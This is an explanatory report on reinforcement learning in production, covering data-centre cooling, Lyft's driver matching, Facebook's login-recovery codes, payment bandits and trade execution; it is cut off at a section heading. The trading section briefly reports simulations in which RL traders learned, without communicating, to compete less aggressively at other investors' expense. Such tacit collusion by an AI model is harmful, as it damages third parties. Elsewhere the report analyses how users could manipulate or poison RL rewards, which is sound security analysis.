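Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did not use a simulator. They worked in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China that host a large video-sharing website. Each room has ten or eleven air-cooling units. Every five minutes the policy receives around 80 measurements and sets each unit's fan speed and how far its cold-water valve opens, a total of 22 settings for the larger room.

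The reward subtracts penalties from a constant:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃Σv − β₄Σln(1 + exp(L − ρ))

Here f is a unit's fan speed, v is its valve opening, L is the temperature of the air leaving it, and ρ is the limit for that temperature. T is the reading of a cold-aisle sensor, where the limit is 25°C. The β weights put the four penalties on a similar scale. The penalty for a sensor reading starts small and climbs steadily once the aisle is too warm. Before weighting, a sensor at 22°C adds 0.05, one at 25°C adds 0.69, and one at 28°C adds 3.05.

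Such a penalty discourages overheating without forbidding it, so the safety of the trial also depended on how the team introduced the policy. The team first inspected the policy's proposed commands without sending them to the equipment. The data centre's operator then let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The software discards faulty sensor data and averages each command with the four before it, which prevents abrupt changes.

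The logs covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, but conventional controllers had produced them, so they contained little variety. Zhan and colleagues therefore first trained a model of how heat moves through the room, which links each sensor to its neighbours and to nearby cooling units. If the model predicts the next state and then runs backwards, it should return to the state where it began. They then trained the policy to maximise predicted long-run reward, with penalties for straying from the logged actions and for choosing actions on which the forward and backward predictions disagree.

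In 2024 the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking the temperature limit. The cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy for each unit of energy the servers consumed. On a small test installation with 22 servers, two other RL methods saved more energy but let the cold aisle get too warm.

The savings are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. Zhan and colleagues compared periods with similar server loads instead of randomly assigning periods to each controller, and they compared autumn runs in which the policy controlled every unit with a few hours under the old controller in May. The percentage covers only the air-cooling units and excludes the chillers that supply the cold water, although the water temperature and pump speed stayed steady when the policy took over. In the second room, the air-cooling units used 6.03% as much energy as the servers under the old controller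 and 4.85% under the policy at its best, a saving equal to about 1.2% of the servers' energy.

### Which of Google's systems used RL?

Google's AI cooling project is the best known, but people often use its name for several different systems. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system Google introduced in 2016 that recommended settings to human operators. By 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly, under the operators' supervision.

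According to VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), the successor evaluated billions of possible actions every five minutes, dropped those with uncertain predictions and checked its instructions against the operators' constraints. Its gains rose from 12% to 30% over nine months.

Sources disagree about whether this was RL. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts it only if a public first-hand source shows that the controller used RL, not just prediction. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) comes close to providing that evidence. Written by staff of DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, it describes its core RL algorithm as similar to the one from 2018, so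 the 2018 controller very probably used RL. No comparable statement supports calling the 2016 recommender RL.

Google tested a separate system for the server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an RL agent. It explored for a few hours to learn a model of the room, then used model-predictive control, in which it predicted the results of possible actions and chose the best each time new readings arrived. Whether this counts as RL depends on how broadly one defines the term.

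The clearest use of RL in this family was at a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic, rather than in data centres. Luo and colleagues' system, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements every five minutes and sampled about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. An ensemble of neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. BCOOLER discarded a combination if the average prediction for any of these quantities, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, exceeded its limit. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy, but occasionally explored others.

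Training on the old controller's log worked poorly at first. That controller followed fixed rules and rarely changed many of its settings, so the networks could predict energy use well without using the actions, and were useless for choosing between them. Luo and colleagues therefore preferred data from BCOOLER's own, more varied decisions and retrained it every day. In field trials of about three months at each site, alternating daily with the old controller, BCOOLER cut the cooling plant's energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

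### What the savings are a percentage of

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are "not always directly comparable" and may tell other operators little about what they would save. The institute, which advises data-centre operators, notes that Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% is still the standard reference. The published percentages measure different things:

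| | Reported saving | Share of what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Up to 40% | Cooling energy | Cooling without the machine-learning system |
| Meta's pilot | 20% | Supply-fan energy in one region | The usual airflow formula |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14% to 21% | Energy of air-cooling units, relative to servers | Standard controllers at times of similar load |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Energy of the chiller plant | Rule-based controllers that engineers had just tuned |

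The smallest figures in the table come from the most demanding comparison. The old controller had been tuned, which left less for BCOOLER to save, and the two controllers ran on alternate days, so they faced similar weather. A badly run plant could save more than any of these systems did, perhaps without RL.

### Computing capacity and road signals

Cloud operators constantly decide how many copies of a program to run and which machines should run them. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) concludes that RL is not in production at scale for this kind of work, although it seems well suited because each placement affects what capacity is free later. Google's Borg places jobs using engineered rules, and its Autopilot adjusts their resources using recent statistics and a model trained on labelled examples. Kubernetes, the most widely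 used system for this work, by default compares a measure of load with a target.

Khilji and colleagues also retested three influential RL systems in simulation, and the results help explain the lack of adoption. One system decides how many copies of a program to run. When measurements arrived ten seconds late, it beat the simple controller supplied with its simulator by 965 units of cost, largely because that controller kept swinging between too many copies and too few. Against a controller that imitates the one in Kubernetes, its lead shrank to 23, and without the delay it lost.

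Another system, Decima, schedules data-processing jobs. Its developers reported a 21% improvement on a live test cluster, but the code they released cannot reproduce that comparison. Khilji and colleagues measured a 3% improvement over the best conventional scheduler in the released evaluation. Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that they added, so the smaller improvement doesn't show that Decima is weak.

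*ARGOS* (2026) summarises other work, including an RL scheduler that researchers tested on a deployed Kubernetes cluster. That test is more realistic than a simulation, but it does not show routine use by a cloud provider. There appears to be no publicly documented RL scheduler in routine use at a large cloud company, although a company could be running one without saying so.

Road signals are another obvious candidate for reinforcement learning, because a green light at one junction affects later queues at the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* documents systems for video encoding, chip layout and building cooling, but none for road signals. An economics survey could easily miss a city's traffic system, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

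### How Lyft values a driver's next location

A ride-hailing company that always sends the nearest driver ignores where the trip will leave that driver, who may wait a long time for the next fare after a drop-off in a quiet suburb. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft uses RL to take this into account.

Every few seconds Lyft collects the waiting riders and available drivers into a batch. It gives every possible pair a weight and solves a standard optimisation problem:

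maximise the sum of wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, so that
– each rider i gets at most one driver, and
– each driver j gets at most one rider.

The variable aᵢⱼ is 1 if the system matches rider i with driver j and 0 otherwise. RL supplies the weights w, and a conventional algorithm does the matching.

The weights depend on V(s), the amount an average driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. Suppose two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one earns $300 before logging off while the other earns $150. With only those two records, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am would be $225. The weight of a match is then:

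w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p is the probability that someone cancels, d is the length of the trip and γ is the discount rate. V(s′) is the value of the destination, and V(s) is the value of the driver's current position, which the driver gives up by taking the trip.

Suppose drivers A and B are both in places worth $40, and two riders each request a $20 trip. Rider 1 is going downtown, where a driver can expect another $60, and rider 2 to a suburb worth $30. If neither cancels, the first trip is worth 20 + 60 − 40 = $40 and the second 20 + 30 − 40 = $10, ignoring the discount. Suppose also that the chance of a cancellation is 2% for each minute the rider has to wait:

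| Match | Pickup time | Chance of cancellation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with rider 1 | 4 minutes | 8% | 0.92 × 40 = 36.8 |
| B with rider 2 | 8 minutes | 16% | 0.84 × 10 = 8.4 |
| A with rider 2 | 2 minutes | 4% | 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 |
| B with rider 1 | 9 minutes | 18% | 0.82 × 40 = 32.8 |

Sending A to rider 2 and B to rider 1 takes 11 minutes of driving in total, against 12 for sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, and brings in more in expected fares ($35.60 against $35.20). A system based only on present fares and driving time would choose the first pairing. But the weights for that pairing add up to 42.4, against 45.2 for the second. Lyft's formula therefore gives the nearer driver to rider 1, because losing the trip downtown would be worse.

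If nobody cancelled, both trips would take place, so the future values would add up to the same total either way, apart from the discount. Future value has a larger effect when drivers are scarce and the system must choose whom to serve. With only one driver, the trip downtown would be worth $40 and the other trip $10, before allowing for cancellations. Lyft had scarcity in mind when it began the project in 2020, as the pandemic disrupted both demand and the supply of drivers.

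Lyft learns the values online. After each match, it moves the estimate for the driver's starting point part of the way towards the fare plus the discounted value of the destination. If the step size were 0.1, a $20 trip from a place worth $40 to one worth $60 would raise the starting point's estimate from $40 to $44, again ignoring the discount. The system treats each four seconds of idling as a short trip without a fare, which slightly lowers the estimate for that place. Values can therefore adapt within hours. In Miami they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later.

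Lyft builds each estimate by adding up weighted contributions from overlapping map zones, times of day and vehicle types, because a separate estimate for every place and moment would have too little data. A trip in one place therefore also informs the estimates nearby. Its engineers considered a neural network but thought it too opaque for such a critical system.

### Testing by switching the algorithm on and off

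Lyft tested this with a switchback test, in which everyone in a region gets the new algorithm for some hours and the old one for others. It could not simply give the new algorithm to half of its users, because both halves would share the same drivers, and any improvement in where drivers ended up would benefit the comparison group too.

In a simplified version of the schedule, a coin toss decides which algorithm runs in the first of each pair of hours, and the other runs in the second. The following week reverses every assignment, so both algorithms run on a Monday morning and a Saturday night. Lyft discards data from around each switch. In practice, its blocks had to last more than four hours because drivers took two or three hours to settle into a new pattern. Longer blocks meant fewer comparisons, so the test took longer.

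The test ran for about a month in 2021 across Lyft's regions. The share of requests for which the system could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the extra rides would bring in more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the algorithm everywhere later that year.

The switchback design makes the fall in unmatched requests fairly convincing. The revenue figure is less certain, because it comes from Lyft's internal models, which projected a month's results over a year. Azagirre and colleagues say drivers had more opportunities to earn, but they do not report how much the average driver's income changed.

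Two other companies have published smaller effects. At DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, a two-week test in five cities raised drivers' income by about 1.3%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The gains came mainly in the larger cities, and income fell slightly in one of the smaller ones. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports a 0.52% rise in drivers' earnings and 2.2% fewer rider cancellations from a similar system, now in more than 400 cities. Uber trains a neural network offline on completed trips and idle time and retrains it every week, rather than updating its value estimates continuously.

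### Who can influence cooling and matching?

Falsifying a cooling system's observations requires access to the sensors, the building management system or the connection between them. Staff and maintenance contractors may have that access, but the public does not. Customers can still change the readings without falsifying them by changing how hard the servers work, as viewers of the Chinese video site do whenever they all watch at once. The resulting heat is real, and a controller should respond to it. When the load on one rack in Zhan and colleagues' trial fell and rose sharply, their policy adjusted the fans, while a standard controller left them unchanged.

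Rewards and training data are also hard for outsiders to reach. Meta's simulator calculates the rewards, so changing them would require access to the simulator or to the records it starts from. Zhan and colleagues calculate rewards from logged temperatures and settings, so false temperatures in the log would distort both the observations and the rewards. Their design allows retraining every few months. BCOOLER retrained daily, so a false reading could affect its model by the next day.

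Ordinary faults can have the same effect. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted and that their readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. BCOOLER learned to correct for some of this. Averaging five commands, as Zhan and colleagues do, limits the damage from a brief error because each command counts for only a fifth of the result, but it offers little protection against a false reading that lasts longer than 20 minutes. Safety checks may not help either if they rely on the same sensor.

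Ride matching is far more open to influence by users. Lyft updates its matching algorithm using riders' requests, fares, drivers' positions and the outcomes of matches, all of which depend on what users do. Data from each trip helps to improve the algorithm (Kellogg Insight, 2023). Azagirre and colleagues report no manipulation by drivers or riders, so the possible exposures below are inferred from the design.

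A driver who falsified a phone's location would directly change what the system observes. The obvious reason is to appear closer to riders, but Lyft's formula gives drivers another because it subtracts the value of their current position. A driver who appears to be in a low-value area seems to give up less by leaving, and so gets a higher weight for the same trip. This would help only if there were more drivers than requests.

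Drivers can also influence what the system learns without falsifying anything. If many of them stay logged in and idle in one area, the area's estimated value falls, and the system becomes less likely to send other drivers there. Those who remain would then face less competition. If they log off together, the estimate may rise because it includes fewer idle periods. Drivers lose income while they wait with either tactic, and both work only if enough of them take part.

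Riders affect the fares and the cancellation rate. In the update that Azagirre and colleagues describe, the reward is the fare of a matched request, so fake requests might raise an area's value unless Lyft corrects for trips that never happen. If frequent cancellations led the system to expect them after long waits, it would give less weight to sending distant drivers to those riders. Paying for real trips would shape the rewards more reliably, but it would be expensive.

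The app itself lets drivers behave strategically in some ways. The Rideshare Guy's *The 2026 Lyft Overhaul*, from a trade newsletter for drivers, describes filters that let drivers accept only trips towards a chosen destination, or only trips within five to ten miles. These filters limit which matches are possible, and they probably affect the data too. If experienced drivers use them to avoid unprofitable areas, most records from those areas will come from other drivers, who may earn less wherever they drive.

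Lyft updates its system continuously, so a manipulation would affect it within minutes or hours, but the effect could also fade quickly once behaviour returned to normal. Uber retrains weekly, so its system reacts more slowly, and a distorted week could affect matches throughout the next one. Uber's safeguards are anomaly detection and a rule that reduces the use of the value estimates when they become less accurate. It measures accuracy by comparing the estimates with the returns in drivers' records. This comparison would catch a model that no longer fits, but it could miss a pattern that drivers had deliberately created and kept up, because the estimates would match the records.

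## How does it decide what to do after a suspicious or failed login?

Some people who type a password are trying to get into someone else's account, which gives them a stronger reason to mislead the system than drivers and riders have to mislead a matching system. Most services seem to calculate a risk score and compare it with fixed thresholds. The best-documented use of RL for login checks, at Facebook, only chose whether to send a recovery code or ask for the password again after a failed login.

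### Scoring the risk of a login

Risk-based authentication asks for extra proof only when a login looks unusual. While someone enters a password, the service records signals such as the device and its location. If these are unfamiliar, the service asks for something more, such as a code sent to a phone, or refuses the login. *Is This Really You?*, a study of eight popular online services, lists attacks that use leaked passwords and large-scale guessing among the attacks this protects against. NIST recommends the method, but the services do not disclose how they apply it.

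A service can score the risk of a login without RL. In its review of earlier systems, *RLAuth* (Picard and Pierre, 2023) describes a commercial product, RSA Adaptive Authentication, that uses a naive Bayes classifier. This method starts from the odds that any login is an attack and multiplies them by a factor for each signal. Suppose one login in 1,000 is an attack, an unknown device is 20 times as common in attacks as in genuine logins, and an unusual country is 30 times as common. An unknown device alone raises the odds from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. Both signals together raise them to 600:999, or about 38%. The service might accept logins below 1%, ask for a code between 1% and 30%, and refuse the rest.

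Other systems in the review use fuzzy logic or anomaly detection. Picard and Pierre knew of no earlier system that used RL to authenticate users, but services keep their methods secret, so some may use RL without saying so.

A risk score treats each login as a separate case, but the system's response to one login affects what happens next. A forgetful user who has to try again may remember the password, ask for a code or give up. RL might help the system take these effects into account.

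### Facebook's choice between a code and another try

*Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that Facebook put into production. When a login failed, the policy could either send a one-time code to a phone or other device the user had registered earlier or show the login prompt again. A code usually worked, but Facebook had to pay for the message. Showing the prompt again was free, and the policy could still send a code if the next attempt failed.

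The observation included the app platform, the local time, the day of the week and the time since the last login. It also included how many recovery codes Facebook had sent the user, how many login attempts the user had made in the past 30 days and how they ended, and how the user had reacted to each action. The system handled only people who had logged in before.

The reward combined two quantities:

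r = wᵤ × engagement − w꜀ × cost

Engagement is 1 if the user was active that day and 0 otherwise, and cost is the money spent on codes. The weights wᵤ and w꜀ set how much an active day is worth compared with a message. In a later version of the paper, Apostolopoulos and colleagues explain that the cost includes codes users requested themselves after giving up on the normal prompt. The system measured engagement at the end of the day, so it attached the whole day's reward to the last failed login.

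For three weeks, Facebook collected training data by choosing between the two actions at random, with equal probability. It then trained the policy offline on this data. In a simulation with invented users, an even split had produced better policies than splits of 70:30 or 90:10, because the training data covered more kinds of situation.

The training method was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. For each record, training moves the estimate towards a target:

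y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The second term is the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. Facebook set γ to 1, so later rewards counted in full.

Suppose an active day is worth 1 and a message costs 0.1. After a user has failed twice, sending a code gives an 80% chance of an active day, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. After the first failure, half of users would get the password right on another try, which is worth 1, and the other half would fail again and be sent a code, which is worth 0.7. Allowing another try is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If sending a code immediately would give a 90% chance of an active day, it would be worth only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the policy should allow another try first, even though that try on its own is worth just 0.5.

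Before the live test, Facebook estimated how well each candidate policy would do by reweighting the logged data, using a refined method that also draws on the learned values. The weights stayed manageable because 80% of the sequences had only one step.

### What the live test found

For a month, Facebook compared the policy with three alternatives: always asking for another try, always sending a code, and using its previous model. That model predicted engagement and cost for each action without planning ahead. The figures below are changes relative to always asking for another try.

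| | Daily engagement | Monthly engagement | Message cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send a code | +1.49% | +2.81% | +120% |
| Older model | +1.35% | +2.58% | +81.1% |
| RL policy | +1.50% | +2.55% | +70.3% |

The RL policy achieved about 90% of the monthly engagement gain from always sending a code, for less than 60% of the extra cost. Each percentage point gained under the RL policy added about 28% to the message bill. Always sending a code would have gained another 0.26 points, adding to the bill at a rate of about 190% per point, and that further gain is within the margin of error.

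The improvement over the older model was smaller. Engagement was about the same, and the RL policy's message cost was only 6% lower, even though it chose to send a code after 23% of failed logins, compared with 56% for the older model. This is probably partly because users who were asked to try again often requested a code themselves. Users who failed again also added decisions to the total, which lowers the percentage without reducing the number of messages sent.

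The RL policy's savings came from users who logged in several times during the test, for whom planning ahead should matter. For them, it cost about 20% less than the other system in short sequences with at least one active day. Among users who logged in only once, the two systems cost nearly the same per failed login. Half as many users turned off password-reset notifications under the RL policy, perhaps because they received fewer.

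In live use, the policy chose at random 10% of the time to collect fresh training data, so about 5% of failed logins got the action it ranked lower. Policies retrained on this data performed about as well as the first. Continuing with fully random choices would have reduced monthly engagement by 0.7% and raised message cost by 3.8%.

It is unclear whether the system is still in use. *Looper* (Markov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes Meta's internal machine-learning platform, mentions a login application that cut text-message costs by 5% without affecting engagement. This is very probably the same system, since the saving is similar and the papers share several authors. *Scalable End-to-End ML Platforms* (Markov, Apostolopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a dozen applications at Meta had adopted the company's offline RL tools, or begun to, within a month of their release.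 Meta was therefore still using the method at that point, but this does not show that the login policy was still running.

### Account theft is missing from the reward

Facebook's reward doesn't measure account takeover. If a thief logs in and uses the account, the day counts as active, just as it would for the owner. The policy would learn to prevent thefts only if they reduced engagement or increased message costs.

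The policy never decides whether to let someone in, which limits the danger. Whichever action it chooses, the user must still enter a correct password or a code from a registered device. Apostolopoulos and colleagues consider the codes safe unless someone has compromised the device or hijacked the phone number. They describe no other safeguard against theft or fraud, but a company of Facebook's size almost certainly limits password guesses and checks for suspicious logins in other systems. An attacker who could influence the policy would still have to get past those safeguards.

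The paper also says that a "lack of typical-case adversarial behavior" makes the problem easier than a multiplayer game. That is reasonable for an average failed login, which probably comes from someone who forgot a password, but it is weaker as a security assumption because attackers can cause most of the harm even when they are a tiny share of users.

Outsiders can influence some of the policy's inputs. A user's device supplies the app platform and local time, so a modified app could probably falsify them. Facebook records the login history itself, but a stranger who repeatedly enters wrong passwords for someone's account may add real failures to that history. That might change how the policy responds the next time the owner forgets the password. These risks are inferences from the design, and Apostolopoulos and colleagues report no such case.

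### Putting security into the reward

Picard and Pierre's own system, RLAuth, does include security in its reward. It runs on a phone and decides, each time someone opens an app, whether to ask for proof such as a PIN or fingerprint. It first calculates a risk:

R = (1 − (μI + (1 − μ)C)) × S

I is the confidence that the user is the owner, which declines with time since the last successful check. C measures how familiar the current context is, μ weights the two, and S is the sensitivity of the app, such as 0 for entertainment and 1 for banking. If μ is 0.5, I is 0.4 and C is 0.2, opening a banking app has a risk of 0.7. Opening a film app has a risk of 0 anywhere, so it never requires a PIN.

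If the risk exceeds a threshold, the learner should treat the context as abnormal and ask for proof. It receives a positive reward for a right decision and, for a wrong one, a penalty equal to the gap between the risk and the strength of the check it chose. Letting someone through with a check of strength 0.2 when the risk is 0.7 brings a penalty of 0.5, as does demanding a check of strength 0.9 when the risk is 0.4. Picard and Pierre deliberately penalise security and convenience errors equally, although a stolen bank balance is usually worse than an unnecessary fingerprint scan.

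In a test on recorded phone use from 17 people, RLAuth scored 92.6%, and the best conventional classifier in the comparison scored 82.3%. The score is the geometric mean of the share of abnormal cases caught and the share of normal cases let pass, so a system that called everything normal would score zero.

But the recordings came from people using their own phones, and the risk formula apparently determined which cases counted as abnormal. The score therefore mainly measures how well RLAuth learned to reproduce the formula, not how many thieves it would stop. A phone that can calculate the formula could also apply the threshold directly. Picard and Pierre acknowledge that RLAuth offers little protection in familiar places, where a colleague or family member might pick up the phone. It also needs nearly a week of data to train, and treats whoever uses the phone during that time as the owner.

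*Enhancing Risk-Based Authentication in Cloud Systems Using Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Fedah, 2026), a George Washington University thesis, uses RL for a more natural task, which is choosing how to respond after ordinary classifiers have scored a login's risk. The RL policy can allow the login, ask for another form of proof or block it. Fedah trained several versions with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update to the policy small, on two million events from a dataset based on real logins. Their rewards favoured security, convenience or a balance of the two.

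The security-focused version got a perfect score on malicious logins, but asked 20.2% of legitimate users for extra proof. If the score counts an extra check as a success, as seems likely, some of those attackers might still have got in, for instance by tricking the victim into giving them the code. Researchers also cannot tell from a log what an attacker would have done after being blocked. The attacker might return from another address or device, and planning for such responses is the main reason to use RL here. Both RLAuth and the thesis are limited to laboratory tests.

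### Adyen's payment bandits

The payment company Adyen uses a related method in production. Banks sometimes decline genuine card payments, and Adyen can adjust how it submits a payment to improve the chance of approval. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2025) describes a contextual bandit that chooses the adjustment based on 56 facts about the payment, such as the amount, country and device. The reward is 1 if the bank authorises the payment and 0 otherwise.

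Adyen's reward, like Facebook's, has no term for fraud, so a payment with a stolen card scores 1 if the bank approves it. However, Adyen runs its risk checks before a payment reaches the bandit, and removes adjustments with a history of fraud for that merchant, country and currency. The bandit then chooses from the remaining options, usually about four. These checks limit the harm a badly chosen reward can do, but fraud that passes them can still train the bandit to favour the adjustment it used.

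In live tests, a version that explored promising options more often than poor ones raised authorisations by 0.1%, or about nine million more payments a year. Models later trained on its records did slightly worse, which is one of the risks of learning from a system's own logs.

### When criminals profit from the codes

Verification codes also attract criminals who aren't interested in the accounts. In SMS pumping, also called toll fraud, they make a service send many text messages to numbers on a particular mobile network. The service pays for delivery, and the criminals receive a share of the money. According to Twilio's *What is SMS Pumping Fraud?*, the network operator may be part of the scheme or exploited without knowing it. Twilio describes a small operator that accepts a fake company's promise of heavy traffic because larger operators pay the small operator for each message.

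In *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (Whittaker and Lund, 2023), the messaging service Signal puts the cost of its registration codes at about $6 million a year, more than two-fifths of its infrastructure spending. It says toll fraud sometimes inflates the rates it pays, but does not say how much of the total is due to fraud.

Larger figures have weaker support. Elon Musk said in December 2022 that Twitter was losing about $60 million a year to the fraud, but CybelAngel's *SMS Pumping Fraud* notes that Twitter never formally confirmed this. Prelude judged 11.83% of 205 million verification requests in 2025 to be fraudulent and said that blocking them saved $3.26 million, which works out at about 13 cents per blocked request. But Prelude sells protection against such fraud, so it has a reason to find a large problem, and its customers may not be typical.

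None of the sources for these reported attacks on verification systems says that the target used RL, so the effect on a policy like Facebook's is an inference. Such a policy would also be harder to exploit than a sign-up form that accepts any phone number, because Facebook's codes went to numbers already registered to accounts with a login history. Criminals would first have to create or take over such accounts, attach numbers that earn them money, and then fail to log in on purpose.

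Suppose they did, and that an active day is again worth 1 and a message costs 0.1. Among genuine users in some group, a code leads to an active day 80% of the time and another try 60% of the time, so the two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.6. The fraudulent accounts never log in, so sending them a code is worth −0.1 and asking them to try again is worth 0. If the policy cannot tell the two kinds of account apart, it learns the average:

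| Fraudulent share of failed logins | Value of sending a code | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Above 50%, asking again has the higher value. After retraining, the policy would stop sending most codes to that group, which would cut the criminals' income but also lock out some genuine users. The bills and login records would be accurate, but the policy would learn the wrong lesson about genuine users from them. This is a form of reward poisoning.

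The criminals could avoid this by using the codes. If they read a code and log in, the account counts as active and earns a reward of 1 for the day, minus the cost of its messages. With these weights, an account could receive nine paid messages in a day and still earn 0.1, compared with 0 if it never got in. The policy might then learn to send codes to such accounts. Facebook did not publish its weights, so the real break-even point could be much lower or higher.

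Even if the policy learned not to send codes to the fraudulent accounts, its random exploration would still send one after about 5% of their failed logins, so the fraud would keep earning some money. To stop those messages, Facebook would have to block suspicious numbers before the policy acts, much as Adyen checks payments before they reach its bandit.

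## How does it execute trades, and what can trading systems learn to do to one another?

In a stock market, every order a trader places changes what other traders' software observes. At least two institutions use RL in production. The Canadian bank RBC uses it to split clients' large orders into small ones, and the Nasdaq exchange uses it to decide how long one type of order must wait before it can trade. In simulations, traders that used RL to profit from private information learned, without communicating, to compete less aggressively than they could, at other investors' expense.

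### The order book

Most shares trade through a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the midpoint between them serves as the current price. A trader can add a limit order to the book and wait, or send a market order, which trades immediately at the best prices available.

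Suppose sellers offer 500 shares at $20.00, 500 at $20.01, 500 at $20.02 and more at $20.03. A market order for 1,500 shares takes the first three lots at an average of $20.01 and raises the lowest asking price to $20.03. This effect of an order on the price is called market impact. If the buyer instead bought 500 shares at a time, waiting between purchases for new sellers to appear at $20.00, the shares would cost $15 less in total. But the price might rise for unrelated reasons during the wait, or other traders might notice the pattern and buy first.

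Brokers call the client's whole order the parent order and the pieces child orders. Choosing the child orders suits RL because each purchase changes the order book and leaves fewer shares to buy in less time. The broker knows the average price only when the parent order is complete.

### What counts as a good price

A common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by the number of shares. If 600 shares trade at $10.00 and 400 at $10.10, the VWAP is:

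(600 × 10.00 + 400 × 10.10) / 1,000 = $10.04

A system that bought at an average of $10.06 therefore paid two cents a share more than the benchmark.

The system's own trades are part of that benchmark. Suppose it bought 200 of the 1,000 shares, 80 at $10.00 and 120 at $10.10, which averages $10.06. The other 800 shares traded at an average of $10.035, so the system paid 2.5 cents more than everyone else, although its measured cost is only two cents. In general, if the system accounts for a fraction s of the volume:

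measured cost = (1 − s) × (own average price − everyone else's average price)

A system that did all the buying in a period would match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) exactly, however far it pushed up the price. Even a smaller buyer can raise the VWAP, because other people's later trades happen at the higher price. A reward based on VWAP therefore only partly penalises market impact.

Another benchmark is the arrival price, the market price when the client's order came in. If that was $9.98 and the system bought at $10.06, the trading cost was eight cents a share. This includes the full impact of the system's own orders, but also any price rise the system did not cause, so the measure is noisier.

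*Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) tests two RL policies in a simulator, measuring their costs against the arrival price. On 4,900 orders worth $21 billion, the better policy cost 2.13 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 5.23 for a schedule designed to follow the VWAP. The difference of 3.1 basis points comes to about $6.5 million on $21 billion of orders.

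The orders were real in size, but the market's reaction was simulated. In the simulator, impact grows with the square root of the volume, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far, and the effect then fades. This model had an out-of-sample R² of just over 0.02 on data from more than 400 US shares, so it explained only about 2% of the variation. A low figure is expected because most price movements have nothing to do with any one order. But it makes the model's estimate of impact hard to check, and impact is what the policy learned to reduce. The work has been done only in the laboratory.

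### RBC's Aiden

Aiden, which RBC developed with its research centre, RBC Borealis, is the best-documented RL system that executes trades for clients. RBC Borealis describes how Aiden works in a technical article.

Aiden takes several hundred features as input. Market features summarise the order book, including recent price changes, how easily shares are being traded, and whether buyers or sellers have more volume waiting. "Self-aware" features describe Aiden's own situation, such as how aggressively it has traded recently and how many shares it still has to buy or sell. Its developers scale the market features so that one policy can handle both cheap and expensive shares.

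The policy's actions are levels of aggressiveness. At one extreme it pays the seller's asking price and trades immediately, and at the other it does nothing or withdraws its waiting orders. The policy assigns a probability to each level, and Aiden picks one at random according to those probabilities. Other software then turns the chosen level into limit orders with exact prices and sizes.

In the version RBC Borealis describes, the reward is based on the gap between the market's VWAP and the price Aiden achieved. Since the VWAP is unknown until the period ends, a second output of the neural network, called the critic, estimates the total reward to expect from each situation. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely next time. The network also passes a summary of its inputs so far to the next step, because a single view of the order book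 leaves out a lot of information.

Training uses PPO, the method that keeps each update to the policy small. It compares an action's new probability with its old one:

f = new probability / old probability

Once f rises above 1 + ε for a good action, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, pushing it further in that update gains nothing. If ε is 0.2 and the policy chooses an action 10% of the time, training could reward raising that to about 12% after one lucky result, but no further. This matters in a market, where a purchase often looks good only because the price happened to rise afterwards.

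Aiden learned in a simulated market built from past trading data. RBC Borealis says several RL agents can train in the same simulated market, competing with and learning from one another, which speeds up training. Past data can show which orders were waiting at 10:15, but not how the traders who placed them would have reacted if Aiden had bought 500 shares. Competing RL agents can react to its trades, but not necessarily as the hedge funds and market makers Aiden meets in use would. RBC Borealis does not explain how its simulator handles this and gives no performance figures.

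### How far Aiden has spread

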